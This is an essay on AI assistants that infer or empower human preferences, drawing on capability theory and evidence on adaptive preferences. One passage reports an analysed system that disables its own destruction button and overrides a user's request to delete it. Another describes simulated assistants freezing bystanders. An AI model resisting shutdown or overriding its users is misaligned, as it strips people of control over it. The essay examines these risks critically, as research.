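Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reach. At each moment, the system receives the reward

U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η

where the sum runs over all the people affected. In the simulation ξ was 1 and η was 1.1. Setting η above 1 discourages the system from giving people a lot of power at one time and very little at another.

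Suppose Asha can reach 2 goals and a well-connected graduate can reach 16. With ξ at 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625. Doubling Asha's options lowers the sum by 0.25, while doubling the graduate's lowers it by about 0.03, so the system has much more reason to help Asha. The graduate's keener desire for help makes no difference, which avoids the bias against the underdog that worried Sen.

Heitzig and Potham penalize inequality because they don't want an AI system to concentrate power in a few hands. They rely on the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving some of a good from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the recipient doesn't end up better off than the giver.

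Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from axioms. If I is each person's power in bits, the power of the whole population at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

One axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged, which keeps the focus on people who have little. The second is the Pigou–Dalton principle, and under the third, some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to someone equally powerful. Heitzig and Potham prove that either the second or the third axiom, together with more technical conditions, leads to this formula. With ξ at 1, a pair of people with 1 bit and 3 bits scores 0.68, while a pair with 2 bits each scores 1.

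The final objective takes account of time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

γ gives less weight to later times, η penalizes uneven power over time, and ρ penalizes uncertainty about how things will turn out. E is the average over possible futures.

The parameter ξ also determines how well the objective protects a person's last real choice. Suppose Asha and two other people have two options each. With ξ at 1, no gain to one of the others could justify reducing Asha to a single option. But if both of them went from two options to eight, the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25, and the system would count this as an improvement even though Asha had lost her only choice. In general, gains to k other people who also start with two options cannot outweigh Asha's loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect her against gains to a million such people, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and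 Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

The 2026 paper works out what a system with this objective would do, without simulating it. Some results are reassuring. For example, if a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the system may ask her once to confirm an order, but it eventually obeys, because she can't reach her goals if it never carries out her orders. This partly answers the problem of the hovering copilot.

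More worryingly, in most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyze, the system lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. If Asha asked to delete the app so she could look for work without it, an assistant designed to avoid guessing what she wants would override her explicit request. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such refusals are undesirable, because they happen only when they increase people's total power. But on Terlazzo's view, Asha is entitled to make this kind of judgment about her own good herself.

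### What the proposal takes from Sen and Nussbaum

The 2025 paper cites Sen and Nussbaum in support of a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. It doesn't use a list of capabilities, because such lists are hard to compile and an AI system would need a deep understanding of what the items mean. The 2026 paper credits the capability approach with inspiring its measure of power. It also calls on AI researchers to debate whether systems should pursue rewards or human power, much as economists have debated welfare and capabilities.

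Heitzig and Potham do not judge which capabilities matter. Their formula for individual power gives every possible goal equal weight. Sen rejects a fixed list of capabilities but wants public discussion to select and weight them.

Heitzig and Potham's penalty for inequality partly resembles Nussbaum's rule that one person's surplus can't make up for another's shortfall. But Nussbaum sets a separate floor for each capability, while they add up all of a person's goals before comparing her with anyone else. If Asha lost access to a doctor, enough extra television channels could in principle restore her score.

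### Which options count

Nussbaum wouldn't accept that exchange because, as *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) emphasizes, she protects certain central freedoms in particular.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose Asha can get a job in any of eight nearby shops, and then offices start hiring people like her. If the system treats all office work as one outcome, her power rises from 3 bits to about 3.17. If it distinguishes 24 offices, her power rises to 5 bits, although the change in her life is the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose the goals. But somebody still has to decide how much detail a state includes, which the two researchers list among the things that could go wrong.

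A better defense of their approach is that important options tend to lead to other options. Good health and the ability to read help with almost any goal, unlike another brand of cereal. A system that looked far enough ahead might therefore protect health and literacy without being told to. Agents that maximize their own empowerment provide some evidence for this. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimated empowerment by the number of skills an agent could carry out from a given state, and found that agents trained to increase it learned to build a house in the game Crafter. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* predicts that such agents will pursue knowledge, wealth and health, among other things. An agent working for Asha would presumably pursue these for her.

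That would cover a good part of Nussbaum's list but would leave out things that people value for their own sake, some of which reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family less free to travel. They don't want assistants to stop people from having children, but an assistant that only counted options might. Similarly, if Asha's mother needs care at midday, the quickest way to widen Asha's options might be to persuade her to put her mother in a home.

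Designers could try to fix this by giving some goals more weight than others. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the system learns. This would be a compromise between their approach and an assistance game, but it would also bring back the original problem, because after two years of clicks, office work would have almost no weight for Asha. Weights based on what people in general want would be better, and Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about people. This should work for bookkeeping, which plenty of people want to do, but less well for something that most people in the data had learned to live without. Weights that don't depend on anyone's wants have to come from a view about what people need, and a list like Nussbaum's is an obvious source.

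### When one person's options shrink another's

Protecting one person's options can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that worked for one user in a small grid while a bystander pursued her own goals. They generated 400 random layouts and checked whether the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

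An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goals disempowered the bystander in 49 to 96 percent. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-maximizing assistant expected the bystander to move at random and so had less reason to stop her.

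At least in these grids, the assistant therefore harmed bystanders less when it counted options than when it inferred goals, but it still harmed them a lot. Sometimes it did so by ignoring the bystander. In one layout she started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to reach that corner. A job assistant that worked only for the graduate would likewise have no reason to help Asha past an obstacle that didn't affect him.

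Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had previously lost out, this raised her empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize.

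Heitzig and Potham's objective does offer an answer, since it gives more weight to people with less power. If Asha and the graduate were competing for one opening, their system would generally favor Asha. But they acknowledge that they have not studied how people affect one another's goals and power, which is a serious gap for this subject. Vasanti's husband could beat her and keep her dependent on him, and a count of the goals he could reach would include these. The system would probably still help Vasanti, because she had fewer options than he did. But his loss of control over her would count against helping her, whereas Nussbaum, who thinks that some freedoms are harmful, needn't count it at all.

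### Options that nobody takes

Giving Asha an option she would never consider may do nothing for her. If she no longer wants office work and the system persuades an office to offer her a job, her power rises slightly, but she carries on as before.

Heitzig and Potham reply that people's goals change and are hard to predict, so the system should assume they might change at any time. Asha's old wish could come back, and then she would be glad the offer was there. This is a good reason to keep the office job open but a much weaker reason to provide things that hardly anyone will ever want, and an unweighted count gives both the same weight.

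Their measure does distinguish an option a person doesn't want from one that wouldn't occur to her. If Asha wanted better pay but would never think of looking across the city, her chance of getting the office job would be low, and the system would gain little by making the job available to her unless it also told her about it. Such a system would have had a reason to tell the women near Mahabubnagar about their health before they asked.

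But if Asha knows about the job and could have it whenever she liked, she gets full credit for it, and the system has no further reason to ask why she doesn't want it. Nussbaum can answer a similar worry by pointing to practical reason, which is on her list. Heitzig and Potham measure how well Asha could pursue each goal if she had it, but not how free she is to decide which goals to have.

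## How far deprived people's wants actually adapt

Sen and Nussbaum thought that deprivation often shrinks what people want, while Baber thought that most deprived people still want more and are settling for what they can get. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on this disagreement, but much of it measures something other than wants. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, says that people who live with inequality may get used to it, not know that society could change, lose hope, resign themselves to fate, or come to think the arrangement is legitimate.

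A person can undergo some of these changes without the others, so it helps to separate four things that may adapt:

| What may adapt | How a researcher could measure it | What adaptation would look like in Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask her to rate her life from 0 to 10, year after year | Her rating falls after the rejections and later recovers |
| Judgment of her own condition | Ask whether she is healthy or fairly paid, and compare her answer with an outside measure | She calls her pay normal, though people with her skills earn nearly twice as much |
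| Wants | Ask what she would choose if everything were open to her, or open an option and watch | She would no longer take the office job |
| Behavior | Record what she applies for | She stops applying |

Deprivation can change people's mood or behavior without changing what they want, and only a change in wants counts as an adaptive preference. A man who loses a leg may be cheerful again within a few years and still want the leg back. A woman who stops applying for jobs because the bus route closed may still want to work.

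### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

The most famous evidence concerns judgment. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the public health researchers Lal and Seal surveyed the people of Singur, near Calcutta. They published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), and Sen later drew attention to a comparison between widows and widowers.

Nussbaum reports that 45.6 percent of the widowers and 2.5 percent of the widows rated their health as ill or indifferent. The first figure seems to be a slip, because in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen gave 48.5 percent of widowers and 2.5 percent of widows for the two answers together, and 45.6 percent of widowers and no widows for "indifferent" health alone. In *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) gives no percentages and describes the result as a difference in how often each group complained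 of indifferent health.

The slip hardly changes the size of the gap between widowers and widows, nearly all of which comes from the vaguer answer, "indifferent" health. Subtracting the widowers who gave that answer leaves about 3 percent who called themselves ill, which is close to the figure for widows. People can recognize a fever without thinking much about what they are entitled to expect, but whether someone calls her health "indifferent" depends on what she thinks a normal body feels like. This fits Sen's view that the widows had come to accept discomfort as part of life.

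It also fits other explanations. The widowers may really have been less healthy. Widowers are unusual in India, because wives are on average about six years younger than their husbands and widowed men are more likely than widowed women to remarry. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, cites figures showing that about 55 percent of women over sixty are widowed, compared with only about 15 percent of men. Men who stay widowers may be the ones who were too old, poor or sick to remarry.

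The widows may also have felt ill and not said so. A year after a famine, a widow who depended on her in-laws for food had reasons not to describe herself as a burden. The published comparison comes from a single survey, so it can't show that anyone's judgment changed. To establish that the widows had adapted, researchers would have needed a medical examination of both groups, or the same women's answers from before they were widowed. Even that evidence would have shown how the women judged their health, not whether they wanted to be healthier.

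### Why people in Kerala report more illness

Sen also made a larger comparison, between Indian states and the United States. When he gave his 1992 lecture, people in Kerala could expect to live more than 70 years, compared with 57 for India as a whole, yet they reported more illness than people in any other Indian state. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness but died at extremely high rates. Compared disease by disease, Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Anyone who went by self-reports would conclude that Americans were the least healthy of these groups.

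Sen attributes this to Kerala's far higher literacy and better public clinics, which made its people more able to recognize an illness and do something about it. Seeing a doctor regularly makes people healthier and more aware of what is wrong with them. On this account, the people of Bihar mostly lacked knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that her tiredness is anemia hasn't stopped wanting to be well, so her case resembles that of the malnourished women near Mahabubnagar. Sen also gives two reasons why Indian women report no more illness than men despite dying at higher rates until their late thirties. They have less education, and they accept greater discomfort as part of their way of living, but only this acceptance is close to adaptation.

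The pattern among states has lasted. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) reviewed national surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found that reported illness was consistently above the national average in Kerala and below it in Bihar. Some of the gap is probably real, since people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. An earlier analysis of Kerala, which they summarize, found that people over 60 had about four times the odds of reporting an ailment as younger adults. But it also found that the highest-spending Keralans were 41 percent more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending ones, as Sen would expect.

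Across India as a whole, individuals show the opposite pattern. In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested the view, which they trace partly to Sen, that disadvantaged people fail to notice and report their illnesses. They compared people by education in three national surveys from 1995 to 2004. Compared with people who had post-secondary education, those with no schooling had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the previous 15 days and 1.5 times the odds over the previous year. Srinivasan and colleagues say in their abstract that poorer people also reported more illness in 2014, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the association as running the other way.

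This is strong evidence against the claim that disadvantage usually hides illness so well that the worst off look healthiest, but weaker evidence against some underreporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 unschooled people are ill but only half of them realize it, while 15 of every 100 graduates are ill and all of them know. In a survey, 20 people in the first group and 15 in the second would report being ill. The survey would correctly show that unschooled people are sicker but miss half of their illness.

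To find the missing half, researchers would have to medically examine the people they question, and Srinivasan and colleagues write that nobody has yet established how self-reports relate to clinical diagnoses. The wording of the questions also affects who counts as ill. Indian survey teams in the 1950s counted people who had been confined to bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, which would miss a laborer who works through a fever because she needs the wages. Later teams counted anyone who felt unwell, but that would still miss a laborer who thinks fevers are normal.

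### Poverty and satisfaction

Sen describes a man who is poor and ill but happy, an example of adapted satisfaction. Economists can look for such cases by asking the same people about their lives every year.

Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used panel data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people were poor, and fell further the deeper their poverty. They found little evidence that people adapted while they stayed poor. In an earlier version with 42,500 people, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013) wrote that poverty "starts bad and stays bad". They also found that people who had once been poor were less satisfied than others even after escaping poverty, and that the same number of spells in poverty did more damage when they came one after another.

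These results are more persuasive because the most likely error would exaggerate recovery. A person who has been poor for years may lower her standards and rate her life a 6 when she would once have rated the same life a 4. That change would look like recovery in the data, but Clark and colleagues saw little recovery.

Germany is a rich country with a welfare state, though, and someone who becomes poor there remembers a better life and sees other people living it. Sen was mostly writing about people who had been poor all their lives. A study that looks for a fall and recovery in life satisfaction reveals little about people whose satisfaction was never higher. Comparisons between countries help a little. In *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World*, Angus Deaton (2008) used Gallup polls from 132 countries and found that each doubling of national income went with almost one extra point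 of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. People in the poorest countries, most of whom had always been poor by world standards, did not describe their lives as good. But Deaton also found that people's satisfaction with their health bore little relation to measures such as life expectancy, so people seem to recognize their own poverty more reliably than their own poor health.

Low satisfaction doesn't prove that people's wants haven't adapted, because hunger and worry about rent are unpleasant even for someone who has given up hoping for anything better. But the surveys are evidence against the idea that poor people are typically content, and against the fear that a measure of happiness wouldn't detect poverty at all.

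### Becoming disabled

Psychologists long treated disability as the standard case of successful adaptation, largely because of a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues. The researchers interviewed 29 people paralyzed in accidents, once each, and found them clearly less happy than a comparison group, though less unhappy than most readers expected.

Two later studies followed people from before they became disabled, and they disagree about how far satisfaction recovers. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Richard Lucas (2007) tracked 679 people in a German survey and 272 in a British one. Their satisfaction dropped by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, with the largest drops among the severely disabled, and recovered little in the following years. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) used the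 same British survey and estimated that people regained 30 to 50 percent of the satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. If someone's satisfaction fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale, it would recover to between 4.3 and 4.5 by Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate, but stay near 4 by Lucas's.

The two teams modeled the data differently, and both estimates are uncertain because the British survey included few disabled people. Neither team found full recovery, so an official who dismisses a disabled person's contentment on the grounds that people adapt to anything is relying on a generalization that the panel data don't support.

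The figures don't settle Barnes's question of whether disability itself makes a life worse, since a newly disabled person may also lose her job, income and some of her friends. They also leave out people born disabled, who have no earlier rating. Many of the satisfied disabled people in that debate were born disabled, and it would be odd to say they adapted to losing something they never had.

### Three experiments with options and beliefs

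Surveys of satisfaction and health don't show what people would do if their circumstances changed. Three teams of economists studied this directly, two by running experiments and one by using a lottery that the Indian government had already held.

*On Her Own Account* (Erica Field, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in 197 groups of villages in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. A federal program there offers rural households paid manual work, and officials usually paid a woman's wages into an account that belonged to the male head of her household. The researchers offered women in randomly chosen places their own bank accounts. Some of these women were also trained to use the account, some had their wages paid directly into it, and some got both.

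Women who got the training and the direct payments did more paid work than women who got only an account. They worked more for the federal program, but also for private employers, who paid them the same way as before. Field and colleagues infer that social norms against women working had been holding them back, and that control over some money gave them more say at home. The effects were largest in households where women had worked little and where the norms against it were strongest. Before the experiment, these women's behavior would have suggested that they had little interest in paid work, but for many of them the obstacle was a constraint inside the household.

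Their attitudes also changed later. After three years, women in the group with training and direct payments were more accepting of women having jobs, and their husbands expected less disapproval from neighbors. Sen would say that people's views of what is proper changed after their opportunities did. It is hard to say how much of the earlier disapproval was sincere and how much was caution in answering a stranger's questions.

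The second experiment changed men's beliefs about other men's views. In Saudi Arabia at the time, husbands usually had a say in whether their wives worked. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020) brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about thirty from the same area. They asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and how many others in the room he thought agreed. About 87 percent agreed, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others did.

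The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 percent of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6 percent in the other group. About 6 percent of wives in the informed group had interviewed for one, compared with about 1 percent in the other. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

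This result points to a mistaken belief held by the husbands rather than the wives. Nobody had tried to change what the wives wanted, yet within a few months more of them were applying for work. Their earlier inactivity was therefore poor evidence that they preferred to stay at home, which fits Baber's account.

The third study comes closest to measuring wants. In 1993 India began reserving a third of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal the authorities chose the villages at random. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2012) compares villages that had been required to have a woman leader for two election cycles with villages that had never been required to. In 8,453 surveys across 495 villages, the researchers asked adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents about the education, marriage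 and work that each hoped for.

In villages without the reservation, parents had higher hopes for boys than for girls, and girls had lower hopes for themselves than boys did. In villages where women had led for two cycles, the gap was 20 percent smaller in parents' hopes and 32 percent smaller in adolescents' own hopes. The gender gap in completed schooling disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

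Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved in these villages, and concluded that the girls were mainly responding to the example of women leaders. This is good evidence that girls' ambitions had been smaller than they would have been in a village where women held power, which is roughly what Sen and Nussbaum claim. A skeptic could say that the girls had always wanted more and had only now learned that a woman could get it. The two explanations may be hard to tell apart at fourteen, because a girl who has never seen a woman run anything may not have formed a wish to do so, and so would have no wish to suppress.

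### Which view fits which part of life

The evidence on adult women's work supports Baber's view. In both experiments, some women took up paid work or started looking for it soon after someone removed an obstacle, without first needing training in self-respect. It seems more likely that they already wanted the work than that they came to want it within a few months.

However, an average effect mostly reflects the people who were closest to changing their minds. About 84 percent of the wives in the informed group in Riyadh still hadn't applied for a job outside the home. Some of them probably liked their lives as they were, some had small children or husbands who still objected, and some may have stopped wanting a job years earlier. We can't tell from the experiment how many belong in each group, and any women whose wants had faded would be among those who didn't respond to the information.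 So there is much better evidence that constraint and false belief are common than that adaptation is rare.

The evidence on ambitions formed in childhood favors Sen and Nussbaum. The girls in West Bengal had grown up with the low expectations, and their hopes rose after years of living under women leaders. If wants adapt at all, they plausibly adapt most in people who are still deciding what to want. But only one of these studies bears directly on childhood ambitions, and it followed villages rather than individual girls.

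Health is harder to classify. Sen is probably right that people with little schooling or medical care overlook some of their illnesses, but the surveys by education show that they notice enough to report being sicker than everyone else. When they do overlook an illness, it is mostly from ignorance, and Baber and Nussbaum would both start by sending a health worker. Sen's poor man who is satisfied with his life looks like an exception, at least in Germany. That somewhat weakens the factual side of Sen's case against measuring welfare by happiness, but not his argument that the man would have a claim to help even if he were happy.

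Asha falls between the cases that researchers have studied. She had only just become an adult when the offices ignored her, and she has had many years to get used to it. Her assistant can't use these studies to calculate the chance that her old wish has faded. But they suggest checking for a missing bus or a mistaken belief about certificates before suspecting a deeper cause. They also suggest taking particular care over what the app shows a fifteen-year-old in her neighborhood, who is still forming an idea of what work is for people like her.

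## Whether behavior can reveal that a preference is adapted

In the experiments in India and Saudi Arabia, researchers changed what people could do, or what they believed, and then counted how many acted differently. Asha's assistant has only one person to judge, and its evidence is mostly the jobs she picks. What it can learn from those choices depends on what it assumes about the jobs she didn't pick.

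### What three local jobs show

Many value learners use the same formula to get from choices to wants. If r(c) is the value a person puts on option c, the probability that she picks c is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in her choice set. Better options are more likely, but every option has some chance. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost never misses. Computer scientists often treat the leftover randomness as error. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, reach the same formula by assuming that people always pick what is best for them, partly for reasons an observer can't see.

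Suppose Asha chooses between a job in town and a local one. If she wants more than she has, the town job is worth 2 to her and the local job 0. If she is content, the town job is worth 0 and the local job 2. Let β be 1, and let the learner's prior probability be 0.5 for each possibility.

If both jobs are open, a woman who wants more picks the local job with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and a contented woman picks it with probability 0.88. Each local choice therefore multiplies the odds that Asha is content by e², about 7.4. Three local choices multiply them by about 403, and the learner becomes 99.8 percent sure that she is content.

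If only the local job was open, she would have taken it whatever she wanted, so the learner should stay at 50 percent. A more careful learner might assign equal probabilities to only the local job having been open and to both having been open all along, which would put it at about 63 percent.

| What the learner assumes was open | Belief that Asha is content after 3 local choices | After 20 local choices |
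|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Only the local job | 50% | 50% |
| Either of these, equally likely | 63% | 52% |

The bottom row goes down as the evidence piles up, which looks odd at first. But even a contented woman would pick the town job about one time in eight under this formula. When Asha has picked the local job twenty times running, the careful learner is 96 percent sure that the town job was never open, in which case her choices carry no information about what she wants. (With a higher β this would take longer, because a contented woman would stray less often.)

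The problem also arises outside job apps. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. Stanford's slides use the term "inversion problem" and illustrate it with a professor who writes 800-word reviews of conference papers and a postdoc who writes 400-word ones. A system that measures care by length will rate the professor as more thorough, even though the postdoc is working sixty-hour weeks and writing at midnight.

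### Two ways of being content

Now split the possibility that Asha is content into two. She may always have liked local work (taste), or she may have come to like it after the offices ignored her (adaptation). Either way the local job is worth 2 to her today and the town job 0, so each local choice has the same probability under both explanations. Bayes' rule then gives

P(taste | choices) / P(adaptation | choices) = P(taste) / P(adaptation)

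A preference produced by deprivation leads to the same choices as an identical preference with a different origin, so no number of observed choices can change the learner's initial odds that deprivation produced the preference.

For example, suppose the designer sets the learner's starting probabilities at 50 percent for wanting more, 40 percent for taste and 10 percent for adaptation, and both jobs are open. After three local choices, these become roughly 0, 80 and 20 percent. Taste is still four times as likely as adaptation, and ten more years of clicks would not change that ratio, so the data cannot correct the designer's initial guess about how likely adaptation is relative to taste.

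The learner is right about what Asha wants now. But a reward function doesn't represent how she came to want it, so a more accurate estimate of her rewards wouldn't reveal whether her preference is adapted.

The result does depend on some assumptions:

- Asha's wish has really faded, and she values the two jobs exactly as a woman with a lifelong taste for local work would. If Baber is right that most women in her position still want the better job and doubt that they can get it, their values differ from a contented woman's, and a learner that also modeled their beliefs could sometimes tell.
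- Taste and adaptation go with the same beliefs and the same reliability in choosing. If disappointed people chose more erratically, for instance, the slips would be a clue.
- The record starts after the change, and Asha's options stay as they are.
- The learner sees her choices and nothing else.

A designer can improve the record by starting it earlier, changing the options, or adding other people's choices or Asha's own words. But the learner first has to account for errors about the options, which can make its inferences wrong even about what she wants today.

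### When the learner is wrong about the options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, the computer scientists Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot misjudges what a person could have chosen. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet nearby that holds more. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

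They sort such errors by how the robot's assumed choice set compares with the real one, and by whether the best option in either set was open to the person. They tested each class of error with simulated people who demonstrated routes across four small grids with patches of lava, drawing six random pairs of choice sets per grid for each class. They measured the harm as regret, which is the reward the robot loses by planning with the belief it formed from the wrong choice set instead of the belief it would have formed from the right one.

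| Class | The robot's assumed set | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

When a person is deprived, the learner usually assumes too large a set of options, because it counts options the person never had. If Asha would have picked the local job even if the town job had been available, the error is in class A2 and does little harm on average. If she wanted the town job and couldn't get it, the error is in B2, or in B3 if the app also misses an option she does have, such as paid sewing for her neighbors.

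The median regret was zero in every class, because the robot's wrong belief often led to the same plan as the right one. This may not hold for people in poverty, which tends to remove the good options, because Freedman and colleagues drew the choice sets at random, which they acknowledge isn't realistic. In another test, they gave the simulated person a more human bias. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed she had considered that route and rejected it, and the regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2, though in a different grid.

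They explain that the robot does worst when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes she had, because it then infers the opposite of what she wants. In class B2 this can't happen to someone who had at least two options of different value, because the option she turned down is also in the robot's set and is worse than the one she took. The exception is someone who had only one option. If Asha wants the town job and can get only the local one, a learner that assumes both were open observes her taking the worse of the two every time, and ends up assigning 99.8 percent probability to the false conclusion that she prefers the local job.

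Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err toward assuming large choice sets, since this makes class B3 less likely. That advice seems risky for people with few options. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that a robot could look for implausible combinations of options and choices, and check with the person what she was able to choose. An assistant could easily check by asking Asha whether she could get to a job across the city by nine.

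A more cautious method is to assume that people could choose only the things they have chosen before. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) gives a condition under which this recovers people's preferences correctly, however their real choice sets came about. The main requirement is that a person's probability of choosing each option stays the same from one occasion to the next. For Asha, the method would compare the bakery with the corner shop, because she has worked in both. It would avoid a false inference about offices by drawing no conclusion about them.

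A person may also never think of an option that is open to her. Economists would like to know which products shoppers overlooked and which they disliked, but Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that choices often can't reveal this. They show that someone who never considers an option makes the same choices she would make if she considered everything but ranked that option last at any price. So Asha's choices would be the same whether she had never thought of an office job or would refuse one at any salary.

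Bhattacharya and Martin show that an economist can work out how much money would compensate people for a price change without knowing which options they consider, as long as the change doesn't alter those options. Under that condition, an assistant could estimate what a rise in bus fares would cost Asha without knowing which jobs she had thought about.

When an option disappears, people's later choices may not show how much they lost. Suppose a free bus starts charging a fare, and a tenth of the passengers stop thinking of the bus at all. The ticket data will be the same whether losing the bus cost each of them a dollar or a thousand dollars. Bhattacharya and Martin use a case like this to show that observed demand puts no upper limit on the average loss. Similarly, the jobs Asha has taken since the offices ignored her can't show how much she lost when they did.

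### Wants and rationality together

All of these calculations assume the learner knows β, and so knows how good Asha is at choosing what she values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her habits, biases and mistakes. They ask whether a learner that knew exactly what she would do in every situation could work out the reward and the planner separately.

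It can't. For any behavior and any reward function, there is some planner that gets from one to the other, so behavior on its own doesn't rule out any reward function. Asha's two years of local jobs are compatible with all of these:

- She values local work and is good at getting what she values.
- She values office work, but gives up on anything that has turned her down twice.
- She values nothing, and takes local jobs by reflex.
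- She hates local work and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help here. Absurd explanations, such as that a person acts by reflex, are among the simplest. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation, so that Asha picks what she most hates, adds almost nothing to its length. They also argue, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are fairly complicated, because they include many details about when and how people go wrong.

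Designers always build some assumptions about rationality into a learner, so the absurd explanations are mainly of theoretical interest. They can rule these out by assuming that people are roughly rational. But that assumption also counts against the reasonable explanation that Asha gives up after two refusals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

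Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are settles how they ought to be. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. But they also disagree in patterned ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. A designer and Asha's neighbors might likewise disagree about whether it is sensible or self-defeating to stop applying after two rejections.

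Even with perfect assumptions about rationality, an observer could not tell from behavior whether a preference reflects taste or adaptation, because someone whose wish has faded may be pursuing her present wants competently.

Recent work shows that a good deal of ambiguity remains even when the learner has the right model of rationality. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result, that behavior fixes a reward function only up to a bonus attached to situations. Suppose the learner credits Asha with extra points whenever she arrives in some situation and takes them back when she leaves. Over any course of action the points cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on where she started, so she would behave the same with or without them. If r is one reward function that fits, then so is

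r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is her situation, a is what she does, s′ is the situation that follows, h is the bonus, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ discounts the future.

These reward functions predict the same behavior from Asha today but can predict different behavior if the world changes. The average in the formula is calculated for the current world, including its buses and employers. If a new bus route opens, the points no longer cancel, and two learners that had predicted her behavior equally well may make different predictions.

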